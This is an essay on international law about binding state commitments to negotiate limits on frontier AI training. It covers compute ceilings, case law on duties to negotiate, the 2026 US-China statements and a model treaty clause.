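# Binding commitments to negotiate limits on frontier AI

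## What a duty to negotiate is and why it might suit frontier AI

A duty to negotiate (*pactum de negotiando*) is a legal obligation to enter talks and pursue them in good faith, without a promise that the talks will succeed. A stricter obligation, the duty to conclude (*pactum de contrahendo*), requires the parties to reach a further agreement whose main terms they have already settled. States have written duties to negotiate into treaties on disarmament, sea borders, natural resources and trade. One reason, according to Mik (2020) in *Pactum de negotiando and pactum de contrahendo as international obligations*, is that states can bind themselves to work on a problem even when they sense it is not yet ready for rules.

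Frontier training, meaning training or further developing AI models at or beyond the most capable level yet reached, looks like a problem of this kind. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI all said that AI development needs to slow down, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). But a limit, meaning a ceiling on training, needs a unit, a level in that unit, and a date or condition on which it starts to apply, and people who want a limit disagree about all three.

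### What a limit would measure

A training run is the long computation that adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model performs well. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Sixteen H100s, AI chips made by Nvidia, take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. The draft would forbid any run above 10^24 FLOP, an amount that would take the same chips about two years. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took three times that amount.

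Other proposals set different ceilings. Those compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a thousandfold difference. Some proposals set the ceiling in FLOP per second, which limits the speed of a cluster of chips rather than the total size of a run, and some give no figure.

People fear what a model can do, and computing power is a stand-in for that. The Berkeley drafters would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the finished system. That would require capability evaluations, which test whether a model can, say, break into computer networks or carry out AI research by itself. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, sees two difficulties. Nobody has yet defined capability levels that hold up against a developer trying to get round them, and states may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable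 to restrict. A third possible unit is the speed at which capabilities improve, which Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wants the industry to slow.

People also disagree about timing. The Berkeley draft would impose its ceiling as soon as it took effect. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) addresses governments that see no need for a ceiling today but may want one later.

A ceiling in FLOP is easier to verify than a ceiling on capability, but it weakens with time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If that factor is r, then after t years a ceiling of C permits the capability that would have required C × r^t on the day of signature. At the low end of the estimates, a model that required 3 × 10^24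 FLOP at signature could be trained under a ceiling of 10^24 after one year. At the high end, this would take a little over three months. These calculations assume that nobody restrains the research itself, but the Berkeley regime would also try to restrain it.

So even two states ready to sign a FLOP ceiling this week would have to promise each other something about how they will revise it.

### From consulting to obeying

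Promises about a future limit vary in strength and take one of two legal forms. A treaty is an agreement between states under international law, whatever its title. A non-binding statement may use the same verbs and come out of the same summit, but a state that ignores it faces only political consequences. The clauses below are invented and assume a treaty.

| Promise | Invented clause | How a party breaks it |
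|---|---|---|
| To consult | "Each Party shall notify the other of any planned training run above 10^27 FLOP and hear its views before the run begins." | It starts the run without notice |
| To negotiate | "The Parties shall open negotiations on a limit on frontier training by 1 March 2027." | It refuses to open the talks |
| To negotiate in good faith | "The Parties shall negotiate in good faith, table written proposals every sixty days and give reasons for rejecting any proposal." | It attends with no readiness to move |
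| To conclude an agreement | "By 1 September 2027 the Parties shall bring into force an agreement that caps training runs at a figure between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP and admits inspectors to large data centres." | The date passes and it has blocked the agreement |
| To accept a limit set later | "If the Parties have not agreed on the figure by that date, a panel of five scientists shall choose it within that range, and the Parties shall apply it." | It permits a run above the panel's figure |
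| To obey a limit fixed now | "No Party shall permit a training run above 10^27 FLOP." | It permits a run above that figure |

Consulting means sharing information and hearing the other side's position. Mik distinguishes it from negotiating because it involves no intention to reach an agreement. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the United States and China agreed on in September 2026 seems close to consulting, the weaker commitment, judging by Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

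Between states, the second and third rows of the table differ less than they seem to, because the International Court of Justice has held that a duty to negotiate implies good faith even where the text does not mention it. The longer clause is still useful because a judge can check the sixty days and the written reasons. Loose wording is a greater risk in contracts between companies. Companies that promise to settle an essential term later may have made an "agreement to agree", which a court may refuse to enforce.

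Lawyers disagree about whether a duty to conclude an agreement is distinct from a duty to negotiate one. Mik reports that Ulrich Beyerlin found no case in which an international tribunal had recognised an absolute agreement to agree, and that Beyerlin thought the two duties differ only in how much of the substance the parties have fixed beforehand. Mik treats the duties as distinct. He reads a duty to conclude as obliging the parties to bring the agreement into force, and missing the date as itself a breach. The dispute matters less than it might for frontier AI, because states that cannot name a unit have not settled the main terms, and a duty to conclude would have little agreed substance to apply to. They could still agree on who decides if they fail. The Treaty of Versailles did this in 1919 by giving Germany and Poland a year to enter into certain conventions and having the Council of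 the League of Nations settle the terms on which they differed.

The table's order is only a rough guide to how much a promise will restrain anyone. A generous cap fixed today might stop no training runs, while a panel with power over next year's cap might stop several.

Many proposals for AI treaties take a looser form, the framework convention, in which states first accept general obligations and later add detail through protocols. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* proposes starting with shared objectives and leaving joint action to later protocols. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* argues for a hybrid, with specific obligations from the outset on matters where states already converge. Neither design creates a duty to negotiate by itself. Mik points out that a framework agreement does not automatically oblige anyone to negotiate the protocols, so drafters who want that duty have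 to write it in.

### Whether the details can wait

The policy researcher David Manheim agrees with the common complaint that nobody knows what an AI treaty would contain, but he doesn't think this rules one out. In his view, states that share a clear goal tend to end up with strong treaties, and they can work out the exact rules during the talks. The questions that matter beforehand are whether states share the risk and whether anyone could verify and enforce a deal.

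As evidence, Manheim points to 2021, when governments agreed that they urgently needed a binding instrument on pandemics but agreed on little else. Some wanted fairer access to vaccines, while others wanted money for poorer countries, more reliable supply chains or attention to animal health. According to Manheim, preventing pandemics never became the common purpose, and the resulting text combines various people's proposals but commits states to almost nothing.

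In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all nuclear weapons under international control. The Soviet Union responded with a different plan for the same purpose, and neither was adopted. But states still wanted to avoid nuclear war, and from the 1960s onwards they signed a series of treaties on tests, proliferation, missiles and nuclear materials, each covering part of the problem. Manheim takes the Baruch Plan as a warning against trying to solve everything before the parties have started negotiating.

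For AI, Manheim proposes the goal that nobody builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, until people are sure it is safe. Negotiators would decide which chips to track, where to draw the line and which countries should join first. Even a signed treaty can include a procedure for updating its rules. Manheim argues for starting negotiations. A legal duty to negotiate goes further, but it fits his argument well because it commits states to the goal while leaving the details open.

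Two cases are thin support for a general rule, and in the nuclear case a shared goal did not make states act quickly. Manheim himself says that states took decades after 1946 to agree to stop proliferation, and that the world was lucky that building the weapons went slowly. It is also uncertain how far governments share the goal for AI. People who attended talks in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls.

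### How talks can buy time

The most serious objection is that a promise to negotiate can take the place of a limit. A government under pressure to restrain its AI companies could sign such a promise, after which the pressure eases and the companies carry on training. Whoever was ahead at signing may be further ahead by the deadline and have less reason to accept a limit.

Each side already suspects the other of using negotiations to gain an advantage. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials see any American initiative to limit a capability as a trap. The same article describes an American complaint that Beijing wins concessions by pleading that it is behind. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said the prevailing logic in Washington is that of a winner-takes-all race. A government that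 believes this will value a year of unrestricted training very highly, and a duty to negotiate with no other obligations attached would allow it that year.

Delay also harms some options more than others. Barnett sorts the ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI by how hard each would be to undo. He rates the political influence of AI companies as reversible, losing track of existing chips as difficult to reverse, and both algorithmic progress and the training of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it afterwards takes only a few. The files of the largest openly available models come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a state that deleted a dangerous model could probably never prove to a rival that no copy survived. Detection also gets harder as dangerous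 training comes to need fewer chips, because more of it could happen in buildings that nobody has noticed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably find computing sites above 10 megawatts, roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

Barnett works at the institute that wrote the Berkeley draft, and his ratings are judgements rather than measurements. He also says that it may be impossible to know when the point of no return arrives. But the difference between training a model and running it does not depend on his ratings, and it is enough to show that negotiators can agree on a training limit too late.

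Finke offers a partial answer, which is to apply restrictions from the first stage and decide later when to relax them. The 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer imposed no binding cuts and left the measures for later. That was tolerable because the ozone layer thinned slowly, but he argues that AI moves too fast for the same approach. A temporary restraint that applies while talks continue is called a standstill. It removes most of what the leader would gain by stalling, but it also brings back some of the original dispute, because the parties have to agree now on its unit and level. A rough cap for a year ought to be easier to accept than a permanent one, though that is a guess about politics.

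Several kinds of evidence would help decide between Manheim and his critics. A promise to negotiate does harm if a government cites the talks as its reason for dropping a limit that had enough support to pass, but it displaces nothing if no limit was within reach when the parties signed. If the leader carried out larger training runs between signature and deadline and had no record of negotiating, that would suggest stalling. Manheim's case would be stronger if the thousandfold gap between proposed ceilings narrowed once people had to bargain over it.

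AI also advances quickly. During a two-year negotiation, the computation needed for a given capability falls ninefold on the slowest estimate Barnett cites and 3,600-fold on the fastest. If earlier duties to negotiate typically took that long to produce anything, a duty without a standstill is poorly suited to frontier AI, even if the parties sincerely share the goal.

### The drafter's tasks

Anyone drafting such a promise has five tasks. The first is to make the text binding. According to Mik, states have no general obligation to negotiate, and nobody may presume one. It exists only where the parties showed that they meant to be bound.

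The text must also define the conduct it requires. Rogoff (1994), in *The Obligation to Negotiate in International Law*, asks whether a state under such a duty must approach the other side before it acts or need only respond when asked. A clause on frontier training should specify which, because a laboratory can finish a training run while two foreign ministries each wait for the other to request talks.

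The third task is to choose triggers, which are the dates, measurements or events that start the duty. A date is simple, but it does not depend on what models can do by then. A measurement can track the danger more closely if it is an objective benchmark, meaning a standard that a third person can apply and that does not depend on what the parties later want.

The default rules come next, and they set what happens automatically if the deadline passes without an agreement. If the text has none, a party that prefers the status quo can keep it by waiting.

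Enforcement is the last and weakest part. Finke assumes that the great powers would face only minor material penalties and would comply mainly to protect their reputations. That is a good reason to draft the other four parts clearly enough that any outsider can identify the day a state broke them.

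## Wording a promise between states so that it binds

Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out how states make and interpret treaties, a treaty can have any title and can consist of several documents. A page headed "Minutes" can therefore bind the states whose ministers sign it. A document is binding only if the states meant to take on legal obligations, so even a declaration signed by two presidents may not be. Judges infer that intent from the document's wording and the circumstances in which the states drew it up.

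### A communiqué and a set of minutes

In 1975 Greece and Turkey both claimed parts of the seabed under the Aegean. Their prime ministers met in Brussels on 31 May and issued a joint communiqué saying that the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, should resolve the matter. Greece took the case there alone the following year and cited the communiqué as Turkey's consent.

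In the *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf Case (Jurisdiction of the Court)* (1978), the International Court of Justice accepted that a joint communiqué can be an international agreement, but declined by 12 votes to 2 to hear Greece's case against Turkey. In the judges' view, the communiqué between the two states did not commit either of them to accept a case the other brought alone. The judges read it in light of earlier exchanges, in which Turkey had told Greece that it wanted talks first and then a joint submission.

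Qatar and Bahrain disagreed about islands and a sea boundary. On 25 December 1990, their foreign ministers and Saudi Arabia's signed a document in Doha headed "Minutes". It gave King Fahd of Saudi Arabia until the following May to broker a settlement, after which the parties could go to the International Court of Justice. He failed, and Qatar brought its case in July 1991. Bahrain objected that the minutes were not legally binding. In *Qatar v. Bahrain*, the International Court of Justice (1994) found by 15 votes to 1 that they were an international agreement, because they listed commitments to which the governments had consented and did not merely summarise a discussion.

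Bahrain's foreign minister said that he had never meant to sign a binding agreement, and that Bahrain's constitution did not allow him to make one about territory just by signing it. The judges saw no need to decide what he had intended, because he had signed a text that recorded his government's commitments. An official who signs such a text on AI should expect a court to disregard their intentions too.

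Both cases concerned a promise to go to court. In 2018 the judges applied the same tests to an alleged promise to negotiate.

### Bolivia's case against Chile

Bolivia had more than 400 kilometres of Pacific coast at independence. Chile occupied it in a war that began in 1879, and a 1904 peace treaty recognised the territory as Chile's in perpetuity. For about a century afterwards, the two governments discussed on and off whether Bolivia might get some coast back. In 2013 Bolivia asked the Court to declare that Chile had a duty to negotiate "sovereign access" to the sea, meaning a route and a stretch of coast that Bolivia would control.

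*Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)*, a 2018 judgment of the International Court of Justice, considers nearly every way a duty to negotiate could arise. A state acquires this duty the same way as any other legal obligation, and discussing an issue does not create one. If the alleged source is an agreement, the words, the subject and the conditions of the negotiations must show that the parties intended to be legally bound. Where the text does not say so expressly, judges may infer that intention from all the evidence.

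Bolivia relied mainly on a series of diplomatic documents. Twelve judges found that none of them created a duty. Three judges dissented and found a duty in some of the documents (*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Robinson*, 2018; *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Salam*, 2018; *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Daudet*, 2018).

| Document | What it contained | Why the majority found no duty | Dissenters who found that it created or renewed one |
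|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes of talks, 1920 | Chile was willing to seek an outlet for Bolivia north of the port of Arica | They listed no commitments, and Bolivia's own minister stated in them that they created no rights or obligations | Daudet |
| Chilean memorandum, 1926 | Chile had not rejected the idea of giving Bolivia a strip of land and a port | Chile addressed it to the United States and accepted no duty in it | None |
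| Exchange of notes, 1950 | Bolivia proposed formal negotiations on sovereign access, and Chile was "open" to them in return for compensation | The notes differed in wording and position, and Chile's expressed only willingness | Salam, Daudet |
| Chilean memorandum, 1961 | Chile repeated parts of its 1950 note | Repeating those statements neither created nor confirmed a duty | Robinson, Salam |
| Charaña Declaration, 1975 | The two presidents resolved to continue a dialogue on vital issues, including Bolivia's lack of a coast | The language was political and did not mention sovereign access | Robinson, Daudet |
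| Communiqués, 1986 | Each foreign minister announced a meeting for April 1987 | They were separate texts with different wording, and neither mentioned sovereign access | None |
| Algarve Declaration, 2000 | The foreign ministers planned an agenda covering all essential issues | It showed willingness to start a dialogue and did not mention access to the sea | None |
| 13-Point Agenda, 2006 | Point 6 was "the maritime issue" | Naming a topic does not oblige anyone to negotiate it | None |

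Bolivia probably came closest to a binding agreement with Chile in 1950. When states make an agreement by exchanging notes, one usually proposes a text and the other repeats it and accepts. But Chile's reply added a condition, that Bolivia should compensate it with something other than land. Robinson thought Chile had meant to bind itself, but even he found no agreement in the two notes, because Bolivia never accepted the condition.

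Negotiating does not by itself oblige a state to keep negotiating. In the talks that followed the Charaña Declaration, Chile proposed a new border, offering Bolivia a strip of land and coast in exchange for Bolivian territory. The judges called these negotiations meaningful. The talks collapsed because Chile could not cede the land without Peru's agreement, and Peru made a counter-proposal that neither Chile nor Bolivia would accept. Chile had no duty to resume them.

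### Bolivia's other arguments

A state can bind itself by a public statement without anyone else's agreement, if it intends to. The Court established this in 1974, in cases about French nuclear tests. Bolivia cited decades of statements in which Chilean presidents and ministers said Chile was willing to listen or to study the problem. The judges found no sign that Chile meant to take on an obligation.

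The next argument was acquiescence, or consent through silence. Silence counts as consent only when another state's conduct calls for a response. When Bolivia signed the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea in 1984, it referred to negotiations on restoring its outlet to the Pacific, and Chile did not object. But Bolivia did not claim then that Chile was obliged to negotiate, so its statement did not call for a response from Chile.

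Bolivia also invoked estoppel, a rule that stops a state from going back on a clear representation if another state, relying on it, has changed its position to its own detriment or to the first state's benefit. Chile had repeatedly said it was willing to negotiate, but willingness did not imply a duty, and Bolivia could not show that it had changed its position in either way. A government that loosened its controls on chip exports because another had clearly promised to negotiate a limit on AI could point to the kind of loss that Bolivia could not show.

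The argument from legitimate expectations was even weaker. Tribunals use that idea in disputes between foreign investors and governments, under treaties that promise investors fair treatment. The judges found no general principle of international law that obliges a state to do something because another state legitimately expected it.

The UN Charter requires states to settle disputes peacefully but lets them choose between negotiation, mediation, arbitration and other methods, as does the Charter of the Organization of American States (OAS). Neither charter therefore obliges states to negotiate, contrary to what Bolivia argued. Bolivia also cited 11 OAS General Assembly resolutions on the subject, but these recommended talks and could not bind Chile, even where it had joined the consensus. A UN General Assembly resolution urging governments to negotiate a limit on frontier training would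 not bind them either.

Finally, Bolivia argued that all these things together amounted to an obligation even if none did alone. The judges replied that adding up items with no legal force could not change the result.

### The dissenters' case

Salam argues that a duty to negotiate demands little, because a state that accepts one keeps the right to disagree. In his view, judges should therefore need only modest evidence that the state meant to accept it. Robinson argues from context that "willing" meant "undertakes", because the two governments had decided to make things formal after decades of fruitless informal talks. He points out that the reverse also happens, as when the tribunal in the South China Sea arbitration decided that "agree" in a joint press statement expressed only an aspiration.

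Daudet, the judge Bolivia appointed for this case, calls it overly formalistic to reject the 1950 notes because their wording differed. He reads the disclaimer in the 1920 minutes as covering only the terms of a possible deal, since Bolivia's minister had no reason to disclaim the promise to talk. He also relies on a bargain in which Bolivia made the resumption of diplomatic relations in 1975 conditional on Chile's accepting a duty to negotiate, and relations did resume. Chile denied that the two were linked, and the declaration itself did not settle the point.

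Salam's low threshold has some merit, but Chile warned that diplomats would speak less freely if expressions of willingness could turn into obligations. Robinson answered that the Court had already found minutes and letters binding, and that this had not made diplomats speak less freely. Chile's worry seems reasonable for frontier AI, where governments may want to explore a limit before committing to anything.

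Drafters have to write for the twelve judges in the majority. The three dissenters each relied on a different combination of documents, which is a good reason not to leave a court to infer a binding promise. Two of them, Salam and Daudet, also agreed with the majority in rejecting estoppel and legitimate expectations as grounds for an obligation.

### The American and Chinese statements of 2026

Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. Afterwards the White House issued a fact sheet announcing a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in which the two countries would "exchange views on risks and benefits", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. They would also set up a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, Berkowitz reported.

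China's Foreign Ministry, in its own account reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, described an eight-point consensus that included the dialogue and the incident channel. An earlier Chinese readout was looser. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two sides can continue an AI dialogue and jointly prevent misuse of the technology.

None of these words creates a duty to negotiate a limit. Exchanging views is only consultation. The subject, "risks and benefits", is broad enough to include a limit, but "the maritime issue" was also broad enough to include Bolivia's access to the sea, and the International Court of Justice still found no duty to negotiate it. Mik adds that the parties must intend to do exactly what is promised, not just something similar.

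The form of the outcome supports the same conclusion, since each government described it in its own text, as the Bolivian and Chilean ministers did in 1986. Their accounts differed even on what to call the technology. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Beijing's Foreign Ministry said only that it attached importance to the American position and respected the wording.

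The circumstances are also evidence against any intention to negotiate limits. Weeks before the summit, Trump asked American AI companies not to slow down. Before the talks, he said of superintelligence, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that China's position was the same.

The incident channel and the November meeting have the strongest case for being legal commitments, because both are specific enough for an outsider to check. A generous tribunal might hold the governments to them. But these are promises to talk about risks and report incidents, and a government could keep them fully without ever discussing a ceiling on training.

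The same governments were more exact on trade. They had already agreed to extend their tariff truce by two months beyond its 10 November expiry, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said would give them more time to negotiate a broader agreement. The extension shows that they can attach a temporary restraint and an end date to talks, though it doesn't prove that they had a legal duty to negotiate on trade either.

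In September Trump and Xi also planned to meet twice more before the end of the year, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation leaders' meeting in China and the G20 summit in the United States. To be binding, a joint text from either summit has to pass the test that the Charaña Declaration failed. A speech by one government's minister has to pass the test for declarations, so it must be public and show that the state intends to bind itself.

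### Redrafting a clause on computing power

A 2023 draft treaty for a global cap on computing power contains a promise to "pursue in good faith negotiations", a phrase copied from Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Those words would bind states that ratified the treaty, because they would have accepted the whole text as law. But the phrase sets no date for the talks to begin and leaves their subject to the words that follow.

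Copying Article VI also brings in an old uncertainty about whether it obliges parties to reach a result or only to negotiate. In the Bolivian case the Court cited it as an example of parties promising to achieve a precise result, whereas a duty to negotiate normally leaves them free to disagree. A government willing to negotiate a limit might refuse to sign if its lawyers thought the clause obliged it to agree to one.

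A safer version for the United States and China could read as follows:

> 1. The United States of America and the People's Republic of China shall open negotiations on a limit on frontier training within thirty days after this Agreement enters into force. They shall pursue the negotiations in good faith with a view to concluding a treaty.
>
> 2. "Frontier training" means training or further developing an AI model at or beyond the highest level of capability that any model has reached when this Agreement enters into force. A "limit" means a ceiling on frontier training, set by computing power, by measured capability or by the pace of improvement.
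>
> 3. The Parties intend paragraph 1 to bind them under international law. They shall register this Agreement with the United Nations.
>
> 4. Paragraph 1 does not oblige either Party to accept any particular limit.

"Shall open negotiations" replaces the wording that lost Bolivia its case, which described Chile as "willing" or "open" and said the parties would "seek" or "continue the dialogue". Drafters should also avoid qifiers such as "if possible". Mik describes a 2011 arbitration between an investor, Spyridon Roussalis, and Romania, under a treaty that said the parties "shall, if possible," settle disputes amicably. The tribunal found no duty to negotiate, partly because the clause never used the word "negotiations". It added that Romania could reasonably have believed that a settlement was not possible. In an AI agreement, "if possible" or "when appropriate" would let a government refuse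 to attend talks because it expected them to fail.

The second paragraph names the subject, so neither side can satisfy the clause by talking about deepfakes or export controls. It leaves the unit open because the parties have not yet agreed on one. The clause still needs an objective benchmark for deciding which level of capability counts as the most advanced.

Treaties rarely state the intent to be bound expressly, as paragraph 3 does, because their form normally makes it obvious. But the statement takes only one sentence, and it spares judges from having to infer intent from the surrounding diplomacy, as they did in the cases Greece and Bolivia lost. Registration is weaker evidence and should only supplement the express statement. Chile had put the Charaña Declaration in its own official treaty series, and the judges still found no obligation in it. The two governments should also sign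 a single text. If they sign versions in English and Chinese, they should state that both are equally authentic and check that the verb in the first paragraph has the same force in each. Bolivia and Chile were still arguing in 2018 about how to translate Chile's 1950 note.

Paragraph 4 makes the duty easier to accept because, as Salam explains, the parties keep the right to disagree. But it would be a mistake to add a general disclaimer that the text creates no rights or obligations. Such a sentence helped defeat Bolivia's claim under the 1920 minutes, even though Bolivia's own minister had supplied the sentence.

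If a government promises to negotiate in return for something else, such as access to chips, the text should record the whole exchange. Daudet had to infer a similar exchange from the timing of events, and the majority did not agree with him. The parties should also consider whose consent a limit will require. Chile's offer of territory depended on Peru's consent, and a limit on frontier training may depend on other states that host large data centres or supply the equipment. Those states could join the agreement from the start, or the clause could require the two governments to invite them before the talks reach a particular stage.

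### Who can commit each government

A well-drafted clause must still be signed by someone with authority to commit the state. International law presumes that heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that authority. A state can use its own constitution to escape a commitment only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Bahrain was bound by the minutes even though its foreign minister argued that the country's constitution prevented him from committing it.

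In US law, the word "treaty" has a narrower meaning than in international law. It refers only to an agreement that the president makes with the approval of two-thirds of the senators present, as the Constitution requires. An executive agreement doesn't need that vote, but it binds the country internationally just as a treaty does. The president can base one on authority from Congress, an earlier treaty or the president's own constitutional powers. The president can also join a non-binding instrument, such as a joint statement of principles, which needs no approval from Congress because it creates no legal duty.

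A bare duty to negotiate would fit an executive agreement quite well because it commits the president to diplomacy, which the president already has the authority to conduct. A standstill on frontier training is harder because a president would probably need legislation to impose it on private companies. A later president could withdraw from an executive agreement, but presidents have withdrawn from Senate-approved treaties too, so drafters may gain more from a long notice period for withdrawal than from a Senate vote.

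China's State Council, its cabinet, concludes treaties with foreign states. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress decides whether to ratify treaties and important agreements, and the president then ratifies them. A 1990 law on treaty procedure requires ratification for political treaties, agreements that conflict with existing Chinese law, and any agreement whose parties have chosen to require it. The State Council can approve many other agreements itself. A promise to negotiate AI limits with the United States might well count as political, but the Standing Committee is unlikely to reject a text that the country's leaders have already accepted.

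The quickest arrangement would probably be a short agreement that covers only the duty to negotiate. The United States could conclude it as an executive agreement, and China could complete its own approval before the leaders sign, so that the text enters into force on signature. Any limit the talks produced could go to the Senate and the Standing Committee later. If the promise to negotiate also had to wait for the Senate, the thirty days in paragraph 1 might not start until long after the signing, and neither government would have to open talks in the meantime.

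## Telling good-faith negotiation from stalling

A government that wants no limit can attend every negotiating session and agree to nothing. Judges and arbitrators have developed, case by case, the standard for deciding whether this breaches its duty to negotiate. None of their cases concerned anything like AI, and one of the early ones was about a railway.

### What the duty requires

Before the First World War, a railway ran from Vilna (now Vilnius) towards the Baltic port of Libau. The war destroyed a stretch of it, and in 1920 a Polish general occupied Vilna, which Lithuania also claimed. Lithuania refused to reopen its part of the line until a court or arbitrator had settled who owned the city. In 1927 the Council of the League of Nations recommended that the two governments start negotiating directly about their relations, and both accepted. Their talks the next year achieved nothing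 on the railway. Poland argued that by accepting the recommendation, Lithuania had promised to reach an agreement and therefore had to reopen the line.

The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's International Court of Justice, rejected this argument in its advisory opinion *Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931). It held that the two governments had to open negotiations and "pursue them as far as possible", but did not have to reach an agreement. The decision was unanimous, and The Spectator's *Equal Justice* (1931) pointed out that even the Polish judge voted against Poland. Nobody had asked the court whether Lithuania had negotiated properly, so it did not explain what "as far as possible" requires.

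A dispute over Lake Lanoux, in the French Pyrenees, produced a fuller answer. The lake's water reaches Spain through the River Carol, where farmers use it for irrigation. France wanted to divert the water the other way to generate electricity, then return the same amount to the Carol through a tunnel. An 1866 agreement required France to give notice of such works and to safeguard the interests of people on both sides of the border. Spain said that France also needed Spanish consent.

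In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), a five-member arbitral tribunal ruled for France. Requiring Spain's consent would have given it a veto over works on French land, and the tribunal would accept such a restriction only on clear and convincing evidence. But France did have to consider Spain's interests, satisfy them as far as its own interests allowed, and show that it genuinely wanted to reconcile the two. The tribunal also gave examples of conduct that breaks a duty to negotiate: unjustifiably ending talks, abnormal delay, ignoring agreed procedures, and systematically refusing to consider the other side's proposals or interests.

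France won largely because its offers had improved. At first it offered compensation but no water. It then offered to return part of the water, and in 1954 all of it. In 1955 it guaranteed a minimum of 20 million cubic metres, and in March 1956 it proposed to time the flow to suit Spanish irrigation and to keep a reserve for dry years. The head of the Spanish delegation replied that any diversion was unacceptable. France never gave up the diversion, and the arbitrators did not expect it to. The 1958 *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* let France keep its scheme but required the French electricity company to return as much water as the natural flow it diverted.

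The International Court of Justice put more weight on flexibility in its 1969 judgment in *North Sea Continental Shelf*. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the seabed along lines equidistant from the coasts. West Germany's coast curves inward, so those lines would have left it with a small share. The Court held by 11 votes to 6 that West Germany did not have to accept equidistance, and that the three states had to negotiate boundaries on equitable principles. In a passage that Mik quotes, the judges said that the talks must be meaningful, which they are not if either side insists on its own position without contemplating any change. The talks in 1965 and 1966 had not met this standard, because Denmark and the Netherlands had seen no reason to depart from equidistance.

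France had insisted on its diversion just as firmly. The two decisions are consistent if a state may keep its main demand while making concessions on the terms that matter to the other side. France made concessions on the quantity and timing of the water, whereas a state that insists on an equidistance line has almost nothing left to adjust. A state that refuses every ceiling in FLOP could still negotiate in good faith by offering a limit based on capability, or by accepting a ceiling that starts later.

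Explaining a refusal is not enough to count as negotiating. A 1953 agreement on Germany's foreign debts obliged Greece and West Germany to discuss some old Greek claims further. Arbitrators reviewed the exchanges in 1972 and concluded that the two governments had not negotiated. West Germany had rejected the claims from the outset and given its reasons, and Greece had also refused to reconsider its position. According to Mik, the arbitrators thought a promise to negotiate implied some willingness to abandon earlier positions and compromise.

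### How hard a party may bargain

In 1948 the American oil company Aminoil obtained a 60-year concession in Kuwait. Under a 1961 supplement, the company had to consult Kuwait's ruler about whether to change the concession's terms if Middle Eastern governments generally began to receive better ones. By the end of 1974 several Gulf states were charging oil companies a 20% royalty and an 85% tax, known as the Abu Dhabi Formula. Kuwait wanted terms as close to that formula as possible, and wanted them to apply to past years too.

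In March 1976 the company accepted the formula in principle, provided it could still earn about $18 million a year. The talks lapsed in April and resumed a year later, when Kuwait gave a negotiating committee 45 days to finish. Kuwait first suggested a yearly profit of $4.5 million to $6 million, then $7.5 million. The company offered more than $37 million in back payments and a tax rate that would rise to 95%. When they could not agree, Kuwait set another deadline and threatened to shut down the company's operations. The company then proposed to give up the concession and manage the oilfield for a fee. Kuwait did not answer the company's last letter, and in September 1977 it ended the concession by decree. At a press conference the next day, officials said the state had planned from the beginning to take over its oil.

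In *Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)* (1982), three arbitrators found that neither side had failed to negotiate properly. They asked whether the parties had shown good faith, kept talking for a suitable period, been aware of each other's interests and persisted in seeking a compromise. Both had changed their offers several times, which was evidence that they were seeking one. Under the award, a government may set short deadlines, make threats and have an alternative plan ready, and still satisfy the duty to negotiate in good faith.

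### Who has to prove bad faith

Greece objected for years to its northern neighbour calling itself Macedonia, which is also the name of a Greek region. In 1995 the two countries signed an Interim Accord and agreed to keep negotiating about the name under United Nations auspices. Greece also promised, with one exception, not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organisations. Greece objected to its neighbour's admission to NATO at the 2008 Bucharest summit, and the neighbour, now called North Macedonia, took Greece to court.

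Greece defended itself partly by arguing that North Macedonia had been the first to break the duty to negotiate. It complained that North Macedonia wanted a compromise name only for dealings between the two countries, kept asking other states to recognise it as Macedonia, and was inflexible in the talks. North Macedonia replied that it had been open to compromise and that Greece had been the inflexible one.

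The judges could examine how the parties had negotiated without taking a view on the name. According to the International Court of Justice's *Application of Interim Accord* (2011), a party that alleges a fact must in principle prove it. Greece had not proved that its neighbour negotiated in bad faith, and the judges found by 15 votes to 1 that Greece had broken its promise not to object. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge ad hoc Roucounas* (2011) treats that promise as conditional on the neighbour performing its duty to negotiate. The majority did not excuse Greece, so drafters who want such a condition should write it into the agreement.

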